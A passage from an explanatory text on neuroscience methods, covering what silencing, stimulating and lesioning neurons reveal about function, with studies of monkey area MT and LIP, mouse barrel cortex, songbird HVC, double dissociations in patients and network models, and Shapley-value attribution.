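Researchers can also use a family of solutions to check whether a finding depends on the particular circuit they studied. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, generated 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms but widely different settings. They randomly changed either the synapses or the neurons' own conductances, by up to 100%, and counted how often the rhythm survived. The models differed in how much change they tolerated, but all 100 tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons.

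The comparison was somewhat uneven because each model had 27 conductances in its neurons and only seven in its synapses, and changing more conductances at once can disrupt the rhythm in more ways. When the researchers changed only two conductances at a time in two of the models, the rhythm survived over 62% to 94% of the range for pairs of synapses and 49% to 61% for pairs within a neuron. This suggests that the number of conductances does not fully explain the difference, though the pairs within neurons were always sodium and one type of potassium, the two largest conductances.

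The result may not apply to other kinds of circuit. All the synapses in the model are inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less effect as the receiving neuron's voltage approaches the lowest level the synapse can produce. Fournier and colleagues note that circuits dominated by excitation might be more sensitive to the strength of their synapses, and that nobody had yet run a comparable test on a model of the cortex.

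Synapses seem to matter more in the leech's heartbeat circuit. According to *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, they are the main influence on the relative timing of the motor neurons, and the neurons' own conductances need not differ between animals. This is compatible with the finding of Fournier and colleagues because they assessed a different outcome, whether the rhythm survived. In one of their examples, changing the synapses preserved the order of firing but slowed the rhythm and shifted the timing of the bursts.

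## What do silencing and stimulating neurons reveal, and when do they mislead?

In the much larger circuits of monkey or mouse cortex, researchers usually test a group of neurons by silencing or stimulating it while the animal performs a task. Temporary silencing takes effect within minutes, or within milliseconds when done with light, but it can still hide a real contribution or exaggerate a minor one.

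### Activity that predicts a decision

In many of these experiments, a monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which drift together while the rest move at random. It then looks at one of two targets to report the direction of drift. The percentage of dots that drift together is called the coherence, and lower coherence makes the task harder.

Neurons in area MT respond to motion in their preferred direction. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) behave as if they add up the evidence. Their firing gradually rises or falls while the monkey watches, and changes faster when the motion is stronger.

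In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP and MT in two monkeys, using drifting stripes instead of dots. They first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the display was identical. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons only 0.54.

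The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that it had worked. Silencing part of MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Although LIP activity had predicted the decision better than MT activity, silencing part of LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by only 3.7%, which could easily have been chance. The reported statistics are compatible with a true loss of up to roughly 9% in LIP, but not with a loss close to that in MT.

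The LIP injections did affect behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced their choices of the target on the opposite side by about 9%. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs of compensation in the motion task, but found no change in performance within or between sessions that suggested it. The monkeys also did not do clearly worse in six extra sessions with both targets on the affected side, where the intact hemisphere should have been less able to help.

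Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals did not appear critical to these decisions and might come from feedback or extensive training. They did not rule out that LIP contributes, but that other areas also contribute and make it unnecessary in this task.

### A bias that lasted a few hundred trials

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and examined the earliest trials separately. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after the first silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before.

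In the pooled data from sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were at first right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on the affected side and 80–100% of the time when it was on the other side. The bias then shrank and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

Electrodes showed that the silenced neurons stayed silent throughout. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats offered on the unaffected side. So something had compensated for the loss in the trained task, but not in general.

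Averaging over a whole session can hide an effect like this. Suppose silencing lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points at first, and the deficit shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500. The average deficit is 18 points over the first 100 trials but only 3.3 points over a session of 1,500.

This probably does not fully explain the earlier null result, because Katz and colleagues checked for changes within their sessions, which typically lasted about 400 trials. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, which would have weakened the effects and let nearby neurons compensate faster. They also suggest that the conspicuous stripes gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

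Their results establish that LIP can influence decisions. They give weaker support to the idea that LIP adds up evidence, because silencing it mainly made the monkeys favour one side and had an inconsistent effect on their sensitivity. The researchers' general conclusion was that "causation does not imply necessity".

### Help from the other hemisphere

Jeurissen and colleagues could not say which part of the brain had compensated, but Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) identified the source of a much faster recovery. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, they studied the premotor cortex of mice, where activity during a short delay indicates which movement the animal is about to make. They used light to silence a large part of this area in one hemisphere and recorded the effects.

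After one hemisphere was silenced, the activity that distinguished one planned movement from another quickly returned, but it did not return when both were silenced. The intact hemisphere must therefore have supplied the information that restored the plan in the silenced one.

This result alone is compatible with a single mechanism spread across the two hemispheres. To test that, Li and colleagues cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres, and found that each could still maintain preparatory activity by itself. The two sides resemble copies because both hold the plan at the same time, but they also exchange information that corrects a disturbance on one side. An experimenter who silenced one hemisphere and recorded only the animal's movements could easily have missed both the disturbance and its correction.

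### Recovery in a week and in a third of a second

Even MT, where silencing has such a large effect, is partly replaceable. In 1988, William Newsome and Edmond Paré injected a neurotoxin that killed neurons in a small part of MT. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reports that the day after the injection, one monkey needed three to eight times as much coherence as before to judge the direction of motion reliably. The monkey still performed normally when the dots appeared on the other side of its visual field, and it could judge the orientation of stationary stripes on the affected side as well as before.

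With daily practice, the monkey recovered completely within a week. The injection had destroyed only two or three square millimetres of cortex, so other parts of MT might have taken over. When the researchers destroyed all of MT in one hemisphere of another monkey, that monkey also improved but never fully recovered. Some of the recovery must therefore have depended on pathways outside MT, but those pathways could not fully replace MT.

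A week of practice could let the brain relearn the task, but compensation in MT can also be much faster. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred similar directions. The light came on in a random half of the trials, over 23 sessions with two monkeys. When it reduced local activity by more than about 45%, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less often, as if the coherence had changed by about 2 percentage points.

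The bias faded during a session. In the ten longest sessions, it was equivalent to 3.5 points of coherence in the first 500 trials and 0.7 points afterwards, even though the light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly in the later trials.

Within those first 500 trials, the bias also depended on how long the dots were visible. It was equivalent to 4.7 points of coherence when they were visible for less than about 350 milliseconds, and 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero, when they stayed longer. The light suppressed early activity equally in both cases, and the monkeys could not know in advance how long a display would last, so whatever corrected the bias must have begun within a few tenths of a second.

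Ordinary learning from reward does not easily explain this, because the monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light than without it. The researchers suggest that later areas detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and draw on other evidence, though they call this account speculative.

The size of an effect also depends on the method and the area. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* reports that silencing the primary visual cortex more than doubled the signal strength monkeys needed in visual tasks, whereas two earlier studies of higher visual areas found increases of about 5%. The larger effect could be due to more powerful light and more effective silencing, or to the choice of an area that is indispensable for the tasks. A 5% change is therefore a poor estimate of how much a whole area contributes.

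### When silencing does too much

All these complications make an area look less important than it is, but silencing can also make an area look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats that had learned a pattern of movements, and a region called Nif in songbirds. Both the movements and the songs deteriorated severely, yet both skills recover spontaneously after permanent lesions to the same areas.

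The songbird experiments provided an explanation. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. Silencing Nif made activity in HVC abnormal. After a permanent lesion to Nif, HVC's activity and the song both returned to normal within days. This suggests that HVC already had what it needed to produce the song but could not work properly right after losing its usual input.

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a neuron in the downstream area fires when its total input reaches 10. Other neurons in that area supply 7 when it should fire and 2 otherwise. A second area supplies a steady 4.

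| | Input when it should fire | Input at other times | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both areas intact | 11 | 6 | 10 | Fires at the right times |
| Second area suddenly silenced | 7 | 2 | 10 | Never fires |
| Several days after a lesion | 7 | 2 | 6 | Fires at the right times |

The second area only kept the neuron close enough to its threshold to respond, and carried no information about when the neuron should fire. Silencing that area stops the behaviour, but the behaviour returns without relearning once the neuron becomes more excitable.

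The second area is still a cause of the behaviour by the interventionist definition, because removing its input changes what the animal does, but this does not show that it computes the timing of the movements. Newsome and colleagues had recognised the same problem with their MT lesions, noting that MT might, in principle, merely supply a steady drive to another area that made the judgement.

A permanent lesion isn't necessarily a better test. If an animal recovers, the lost area may have supplied only background input, or another area may have since taken over its function. Behavior can also recover without the circuit returning to its previous state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC in songbirds. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became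 very similar to the originals, although some HVC activity remained abnormal.

Not every disturbance of this pathway disrupts song. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers made Nif's fibres sensitive to light and illuminated their endings in HVC for a fifth of a second at a time. The light altered activity in HVC in anaesthetised birds but had no measurable effect on the songs of four birds. Off-target effects may therefore depend on how much of the input researchers disturb and for how long.

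Timing also matters in studies of eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, permanently removing either the superior colliculus or the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex, causes only a passing deficit in saccades. Yet Lee and colleagues changed where monkeys looked by temporarily silencing a small part of the colliculus. An experimenter who tested animals only after they had recovered from a permanent lesion might wrongly conclude that the colliculus had little to do with saccades.

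Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) caution in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that silencing and stimulation experiments are especially hard to interpret when a function is spread across a large network. Silencing one area also changes the input to many others, so a deficit does not prove that the silenced area performs the function. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that he was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations had different effects. He said the brain operates on several timescales, and any one manipulation may reveal only part of what is happening.

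### Adding a signal

Stimulating neurons in MT can test whether the area merely supplies a steady drive to later areas. If it does, the extra activity should not bias a monkey's reports toward any particular direction. If later areas instead use MT's activity as evidence about motion, stimulating neurons that prefer upward motion should make the monkey report upward motion more often.

MT is well suited to this test because neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, lowered an electrode into a cluster of such neurons and matched the dots to their preferred direction and speed. On half the trials, they passed 10-microampere pulses through the electrode, 200 a second, while the dots were visible. The monkey earned a reward only for reporting the dots' true direction,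 so it gained nothing by letting the current influence its choice.

The stimulation biased the monkeys' judgements towards the direction the neurons preferred. This is strong evidence that later areas use the directional information in MT. *Playing the electric light orchestra* points out that combining the current with a real visual display makes the test more natural than stimulation alone, because the artificial signal adds to activity that the task already produces.

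Later experiments found that stimulating MT also sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed decisions against it. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* compared its light experiments with earlier stimulation data from one of the same monkeys. The effect of stimulation stayed stable throughout the session, whereas the effect of suppression faded. The brain may replace a missing signal more easily than it ignores a false one. But the stimulation used electricity and the suppression used light, so the comparison doesn't show that the difference comes from adding rather than removing activity. In an earlier study, the effects of stimulation also faded, which the researchers attributed to tired or damaged neurons or to movement of the electrode.

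Stimulation also has off-target effects. An electric current can activate fibres that run to and from other areas, so the neurons that change the behaviour may be some distance from the electrode. Katz and colleagues raised this objection to an experiment in which stimulating LIP had slightly biased monkeys' decisions. Researchers also have little control over how many neurons an electrode activates.

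### One neuron or fourteen

In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht reduced the number of stimulated neurons to one. They trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They then used a fine electrode beside a single neuron to make it fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded more often on these trials than on trials with no stimulation, and on average, stimulating the neuron induced a response in about 5% of trials.

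An effect that small is hard to detect in any one neuron. If a rat responds on 20% of trials without stimulation and 25% with it, and the experimenter runs 100 trials of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points. The evidence for an average effect therefore depends on pooling many neurons. Many of the neurons had no effect, and the strongest effects came mainly from cells that appeared to be inhibitory.

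Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, measured how the number of active neurons affects whether a mouse detects their activity. They genetically modified neurons in the barrel cortex of mice to respond to light, and trained the mice to lick for sugar water when they detected the activation. Training began with light that activated many neurons at once, then used focused light to target groups of 200 chosen neurons. The researchers then tested smaller groups, down to five, mixed with trials without stimulation. They also imaged the neurons during stimulation to count how many responded, which was a little under half of those targeted.

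Across 11 sessions with six mice, detection rose steeply with the number of active neurons.

| Point on the detection curve | Active neurons needed |
|---|---|
| 10% of the way from lowest to highest | About 14 |
| 50% | About 22 |
| 90% | About 37 |

Part of the gap between the threshold of 14 neurons and the single-neuron result comes from how the threshold is defined. A neuron that raises the response rate by 5 percentage points would fall below a threshold set at 10% of the curve. Dalgleish and colleagues also point out that most single-neuron studies stimulated cells in a deeper layer of the cortex, which sends output to other regions and may influence behaviour more reliably.

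The mice detected these small groups even though the overall balance of activity stayed close to normal. As more target neurons became active, more of their neighbours fell silent, which maintained this balance. The number of active target neurons predicted the animals' responses well, but activity in the neighbouring neurons did not.

The mice also improved with practice, and their detection rate for small groups rose from 17% to 28% on average between one session and the next. The improvement was about the same whether or not the researchers stimulated the same neurons again. The mice seem to have become better at noticing unusual activity in this part of the cortex, rather than learning to recognise particular cells.

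### Why adding a few can matter more than losing many

In the barrel cortex, adding and removing activity can have very different effects. Mice can detect the activation of about 14 neurons, but *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* reports that researchers who destroyed tens of neurons there found no effect on behaviour. One reason is that the experiments tested different abilities. The mice that lost tens of neurons were performing a simple detection task, which mice could still do after losing a whole column of the cortex, about 6,000 excitatory neurons. The same kind of lesion caused lasting impairment on a harder task, judging where an object was.

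Even within one task, silencing and stimulating neurons can change activity by very different amounts. Silencing can only remove the spikes a neuron would have fired, which may be very few, whereas stimulation can add many. Dalgleish and colleagues used light to trigger about ten spikes in each neuron, or about 140 in a group of 14.

Suppose a later area counts the spikes from 1,000 neurons, each of which fires once on average during the relevant moment. If the neurons vary independently and each has a variance of 1, the total is usually within about 32 spikes of 1,000. Silencing 14 neurons removes 14 spikes on average, less than half the normal variation. Making the same 14 neurons fire ten extra spikes each adds 140, more than four times the normal variation. An experimenter would have to silence 140 neurons to lower the total by as much.

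Thresholds can create the same asymmetry even when the changes are equal in size. In the hundred-vote example, if 80 units are active, the output stays on after the loss of any 29 votes, but if only 50 are active, one extra vote switches it on. A mouse waiting to detect something may be in the second situation, with little activity to compete with an artificial signal, while an animal looking at a clear stimulus may be in the first.

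The brain may also compensate better for a lost signal than for an added one. If other neurons carry the same information, a later area can rely on them when part of the signal disappears. An added signal is harder to correct because the later area would have to distinguish it from a real one. In the detection experiments, the mice had no reason to correct it, since they earned sugar water by responding to it.

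None of these effects measures what a neuron normally contributes. In the vote example, changing one unit alters either nothing or the whole outcome, and neither result matches the unit's Shapley value of 1/80.

We also can't divide the effect of stimulating a group equally among its members. In the detection curve, the first 14 neurons together accounted for 10% of the rise, and the next eight added another 40%. The later neurons added more because 14 others were already active, not because they were more powerful.

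Silencing neurons shows how well the rest of the brain performs without them, along with any disturbance and compensation the loss causes. Stimulating neurons shows how the rest of the brain responds to activity that may be stronger and more synchronised than they produce naturally. To estimate what the neurons normally contribute, researchers would need to vary their activity within its natural range and test the effects at different levels of activity in the other neurons.

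| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing neurons has no measurable effect | The animal can perform that task without them under those conditions | Whether they normally contribute, and whether the experiment silenced enough of them |
| Silencing has an effect that fades while the neurons stay silent | The neurons influenced the behaviour, and the brain can adjust to their loss | Which other parts compensate, and whether they do so in the same way |
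| Activity recovers after silencing one hemisphere but not both | The intact hemisphere can restore the activity in the other | How much each hemisphere contributes when both are intact |
| Brief silencing disrupts a skill that recovers after a permanent lesion | The rest of the brain can eventually produce the skill | Whether the area helped to produce the skill or only kept other areas working normally |
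| A lesion causes a lasting, selective deficit | The remaining areas cannot fully replace what was lost | Whether the lost area carried specific information or provided general support |
| Stimulation shifts judgements towards the neurons' preferred direction | Later areas can use that activity as evidence about direction | How many neurons the current affected, and how much weight their normal activity has |
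| An animal detects the activation of one or a few neurons | The brain can use a very small artificial signal, at least after training | Whether perception normally depends on so few neurons |

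## What can be inferred from damaging several parts at once?

Li and colleagues found the source of their mice's rapid recovery by silencing both hemispheres together as well as one alone. Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain injuries, cannot choose which parts are damaged, so they compare patients with different injuries. They have most valued the double dissociation, in which one patient fails at one task but not another, and a second patient shows the reverse. They usually take this pattern as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate mechanisms.

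### Two patients with opposite deficits

After his surgery, Henry Molaison could not form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat back six digits, a standard test of short-term memory. In the leading model of the 1960s, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. His results fitted this model because the surgery could have removed something that only long-term memory needed.

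The model also implied that damage to short-term memory would impair long-term memory, but the case of a patient called KF contradicted this. After a head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he formed new long-term memories normally. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes how the two cases shifted support towards models with another route into long-term memory.

One patient would not have been enough, because one task may be harder than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, even though walking also uses the knee.

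Even opposite deficits can come from a single system, for example when performance on task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

One patient can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and another can show the reverse, only because they have different amounts of the same damage. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. If each patient outperforms the other on one task, different amounts of damage to a single system cannot explain the result, provided that more damage never improves performance.

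### Does damage have only local effects?

Inferring separate mechanisms also assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the "locality" assumption and argued that it is probably wrong in general. If the parts of the brain constantly interact, losing one changes what the others do. In the songbirds described earlier, for example, silencing Nif disrupted activity in HVC, which was undamaged.

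One of Farah's cases concerns patients who lose much of their knowledge of living things but know far more about man-made objects. If damage has only local effects, the obvious explanation is that the brain stores knowledge about living things separately. Farah preferred the explanation that knowledge is divided by type, such as what things look like and what they are for. People know living things largely by their appearance, so damage to visual knowledge would affect living things most. It could also make their other properties harder to recall, because visual knowledge normally helps people recall them.

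Davies explains that neuropsychologists assume damage can remove components of the mind but cannot add new ones, though a patient may find a new way to do a task with the components that remain. This assumption is weaker than strict locality, but it still requires the surviving components to work much as before. Neuropsychologists also assume that everyone's mind had the same components before the injury. Otherwise, two patients might have opposite deficits because their minds already differed.

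### Opposite deficits without separate modules

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that an artificial network can produce a double dissociation even though neither task has its own module. Plaut analysed a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) that pronounced written words by first working out their meaning. Plaut and Shallice wanted to explain why some patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, while others show the reverse. For example, PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, whereas CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

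The network learned 40 words. It had 98 units for features of meaning, and concrete words had more of these features than abstract words. Other units, called "clean-up" units, exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected errors in the meaning units' activity. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), reports that removing connections from the letter units mainly impaired abstract words, whereas removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

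The network used both pathways for both kinds of word, but to different degrees. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words, with their many features, made better use of the clean-up connections and so depended less on input from the letters. Someone who knew only the two deficits might have wrongly inferred that the network had separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

Random damage to a single pathway could also produce a greater deficit for either abstract or concrete words. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of these 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level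 of damage. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced a disproportionate deficit only for concrete words.

This result is weaker than Plaut's contrast between pathways, because Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation if even one simulated patient fell on each side of equal performance, and random variation alone would easily put a few there. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes the same problem in another network, where the apparent double dissociations were just the two ends of a bell curve. Evidence from real patients may have this problem too, because the patients with the clearest dissociations tend to become the best known.

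### What the defenders reply

Bullinaria argues that many double dissociations in artificial networks occur only because the networks are small. When a network has few units, one unit can supply much of the input to an output unit, and losing it can disrupt performance in almost any way. Bullinaria trained networks on items that followed a rule and items that did not. In networks with tens or hundreds of times more units than the task required, each connection contributed little, and the same items survived best whether the damage removed units, removed connections or weakened all the weights. Items that followed the rule outlasted exceptions, and items that had occurred often in training outlasted rare ones.

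A large network with fully distributed processing usually produces only single dissociations. Bullinaria allows for a different result when regularity and frequency conflict. If irregular items are much more common than regular ones, which group survives can depend on the amount and type of damage. Bullinaria accepts the result from Plaut's network but regards the disagreement as one about whether to call the two damaged pathways modules.

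A double dissociation is better evidence that two sites contribute in different proportions to two tasks than that each site is devoted to one task. It is also evidence against every part contributing equally to everything, because the site of the damage would then make no difference.

Critics have shown that a double dissociation does not logically entail separate modules. Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed it to, because they, like other scientists, look for the best explanation of their evidence. Evidence from the patient KF, for example, made the older model of memory harder to defend without proving its successor. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle but agrees that particular patients can challenge particular theories. Davies's reply is convincing, but it means the strength of the evidence depends on how well the alternative explanations would account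 for it, and researchers often cannot judge that without building and damaging a model of each.

### When either of two systems is enough

A double dissociation requires each injury to cause a deficit, but if two systems can each perform a task alone, damaging only one may cause no deficit. Price and Friston (2002) pointed out in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that brain scans of healthy people do not solve this problem, because if both systems are active during the task, a scan cannot show that either would be enough on its own.

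Suppose people can do a task with system A or system B. A search for regions whose loss causes a deficit would find neither.

Price and Friston proposed alternating between studies of healthy people and studies of patients. Researchers would first scan healthy people doing a task and find activity in two systems, A and B. They would then scan patients who had lost A but could still do the task. Activity in B would suggest that B, together with whatever else still works, is enough for the task. Scans of patients who had lost B could identify A in the same way. Researchers could then test the prediction that patients who have lost both systems will fail.

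In *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies*, Price, Mummery and Moore (1999) applied this approach to judging whether words have similar meanings. In healthy people, the task activated parts of the left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal cortex. Earlier studies had found that damage to the temporal and parietal regions impaired knowledge of meaning, but the role of the frontal region remained uncertain. If a patient without the frontal region can still make the judgements, and a scan shows no new area taking over, that region is not necessary.

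A scan of a patient who succeeds at a task shows only which areas are active, and some of them may not be contributing to that success. The patient may also have learned a new method since the injury. The joint-damage test therefore remains important.

*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes brains that have several systems for the same function from brains that each have only one, which differs from person to person. In the second case, damage to one of these systems impairs the function only in people who rely on it, and an average over patients would hide this.

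### Deleting two genes

Geneticists can remove two parts deliberately. Elkins, Zinn and colleagues (1990), in *Genetic Analysis of a Drosophila Neural Cell Adhesion Molecule*, studied two proteins in fruit fly embryos. Fasciclin I sits on the surface of some nerve fibres and helps cells stick together, and the Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell. Embryos lacking either protein alone had no gross defects in their nervous systems, but embryos lacking both had major defects in the nerve fibres that cross from one side of the body to the other.

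The experiment showed that both proteins matter, which deleting either one alone had not shown. The proteins are too different to be spare copies of each other, but each may only add to a shared signal, without being able to guide the fibres by itself. Suppose fibres need a total guidance signal of 60 to find their way, and the intact embryo supplies 100, of which each protein contributes 30. Losing one protein leaves 70, which is enough, but losing both leaves only 40. Neither protein's 30 would be enough without the rest of the signal.

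### A second lesion that restores a function

Damaging a second part of the brain can restore a function lost when the first was damaged. In 1966, James Sprague reported that cats ignored everything in one half of their visual field after he removed a large area of visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. The deficit seemed permanent. But when he also removed the superior colliculus on the side where the cortex was intact, the cats responded to objects in the ignored half again. Cutting the connection between the two colliculi had the same effect, as Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues (2019) describe in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function*.

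The colliculus on the side of the missing cortex could apparently still direct the cat towards objects, but inhibition from the other side was suppressing it. *Seeing without a Scene* reports that the cat's responses do not return when the opposite colliculus is injected with a chemical that inactivates its neurons but spares the fibres passing through it. The review attributes the recovery to cutting inhibitory fibres that run from another structure, the substantia nigra, through one colliculus to the other. A lesion can therefore have an important effect because it cuts fibres passing through the damaged area, not because it removes the neurons there.

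Temporary cooling can also reverse the deficit. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* describes two cats with large lesions of the visual cortex on one side. Cooling a small area of cortex on the other side restored almost normal responses throughout the blind half of the visual field, but cooling neighbouring areas did not. In a third cat, cooling the upper layers of the opposite colliculus also worked, which is harder to explain by cut fibres alone. The inhibition may depend on several areas.

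The table shows how five arrangements of two parts, A and B, would affect a single outcome.

| Arrangement | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part matters | Works | Works | Works |
| Either part is enough | Works | Works | Fails |
| Both parts are needed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Only A is needed | Fails | Works | Fails |
| B suppresses a substitute for A | Fails | Works | Works |

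Removing one part at a time cannot distinguish two parts that do nothing from two that can replace each other. It also cannot distinguish a part that is always needed from one that is needed only because another part suppresses its substitute.

### The cost of testing combinations

With two parts, an experimenter needs only one joint removal, but a hundred units have 4,950 pairs, and testing one pair a day would take more than 13 years. In the hundred-vote example, there are roughly 9 × 10²¹ sets of thirty active units, and checking them all at a million tests a second would take about 280 million years.

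If the units are interchangeable, the experimenter can avoid almost all of this work. Removing any thirty active units has the same effect as removing any other thirty, so testing one set of each size gives a curve that describes the whole system. If the experimenter cannot tell active units from silent ones and removes them at random, the output switches off after about 37 removals on average.

When the units differ, a curve of performance against the amount removed can hide which ones matter, as it could in Lashley's maze experiments. Suppose that only two units out of ten matter and either one is enough to produce the output. Removing units at random then stops the output only if both are among those removed.

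| Units removed at random | Chance that the output stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 10 | 100% |

The average declines gradually, as if all ten units contributed. The experimenter would have to record which units were missing in each test to discover that eight of them do nothing.

Finding one critical set is much easier than finding them all, at least if removals are reversible and removing more units never restores the output. The experimenter removes every unit, then puts them back one at a time, taking a unit out again only if its return restores the output. After one pass, the units still missing form a set whose joint removal stops the output, with no unnecessary members. For a hundred units this takes a hundred tests, but in the vote example it finds only one of the 9 × 10²¹ critical sets. The procedure could miss cases like the Sprague effect, in which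 further damage restores a lost function.

Recording from the units instead of removing them does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* describes a hypothetical case in which 60 neurons, each either on or off, encode a colour that no smaller group of them reveals. The neurons have more possible patterns than there have been seconds since the Big Bang, and the article argues that researchers might never find the rule linking patterns to colours, however many patterns they recorded. Some populations are easier to interpret, as in the mouse experiments by Dalgleish and colleagues, where the number of active target neurons predicted detection well.

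### Averaging over many lesions

Researchers who cannot test every combination of parts can estimate each part's average effect from a sample of combinations. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, developed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. In the simplest version, the experimenter removes the parts one by one in many random orders and scores each part by the average change in performance when it is removed. This score estimates the part's Shapley value.

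Fakhar and Hilgetag discovered the importance of node 0 in their *Space Invaders* network this way. The average includes cases in which other nodes are already missing, so it can reveal a contribution that is hidden when all the other nodes are present.

Sampling makes the calculation feasible, but measuring small contributions still takes many tests. In the hundred-vote example, a given active unit decides the outcome in only one in 80 orders. A thousand random orders would require up to 100,000 tests, and the standard error of each unit's score would still be more than a quarter of the score.

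A single average also hides how a part contributes. Suppose two parts together produce an output of 1.

| Arrangement | Each part's score | Loss when one part is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | ½ | 0 |
| Each part supplies half the output | ½ | ½ |
| Both parts are needed | ½ | 1 |

The scores are identical in all three arrangements, although removing one part leaves the output unchanged in one and eliminates it in another. Keinan and colleagues' method allows researchers to distinguish the arrangements by also measuring the interaction between the parts. One measure takes the output with both parts present, subtracts the output with each one alone, and adds the output with neither. It gives −1 if either part is enough, 0 if each supplies half, and 1 if both are needed. But measuring every pair again requires testing many combinations, and larger groups can have interactions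 that pairwise measurements miss.

In a simplified version of Sprague's experiment, the cortex scores ½ and the opposite colliculus scores −½. The negative score shows that the colliculus can suppress the function, even though removing it from an intact brain would not change responses in that half of the visual field. A part that helped in some combinations and did equal harm in others could score 0, the same as a part that did nothing.

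The result also depends on how the average weights each combination of removed parts. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every stage of the removal process, so about half of a part's score comes from networks that have already lost more than half of their other parts. We may learn little about normal operation from such networks. Ay and Krakauer (2007), in *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks*, instead weight each set of removals by how likely it is, and average how far each set changes the relation between input and output. They assume that the remaining parts readjust as well as they can, so their measure reflects compensation as well as the original arrangement. Because a system whose parts do nothing would appear perfectly robust, they separately measure how much the parts contributed before the damage.

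### Lesions in a microprocessor

Researchers rarely know the true mechanism in a real brain, so they cannot easily check what they infer from lesions. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) avoided this problem by damaging a simple electrical system. It argued that double dissociations will typically not reveal a system's modules, even when it has them.

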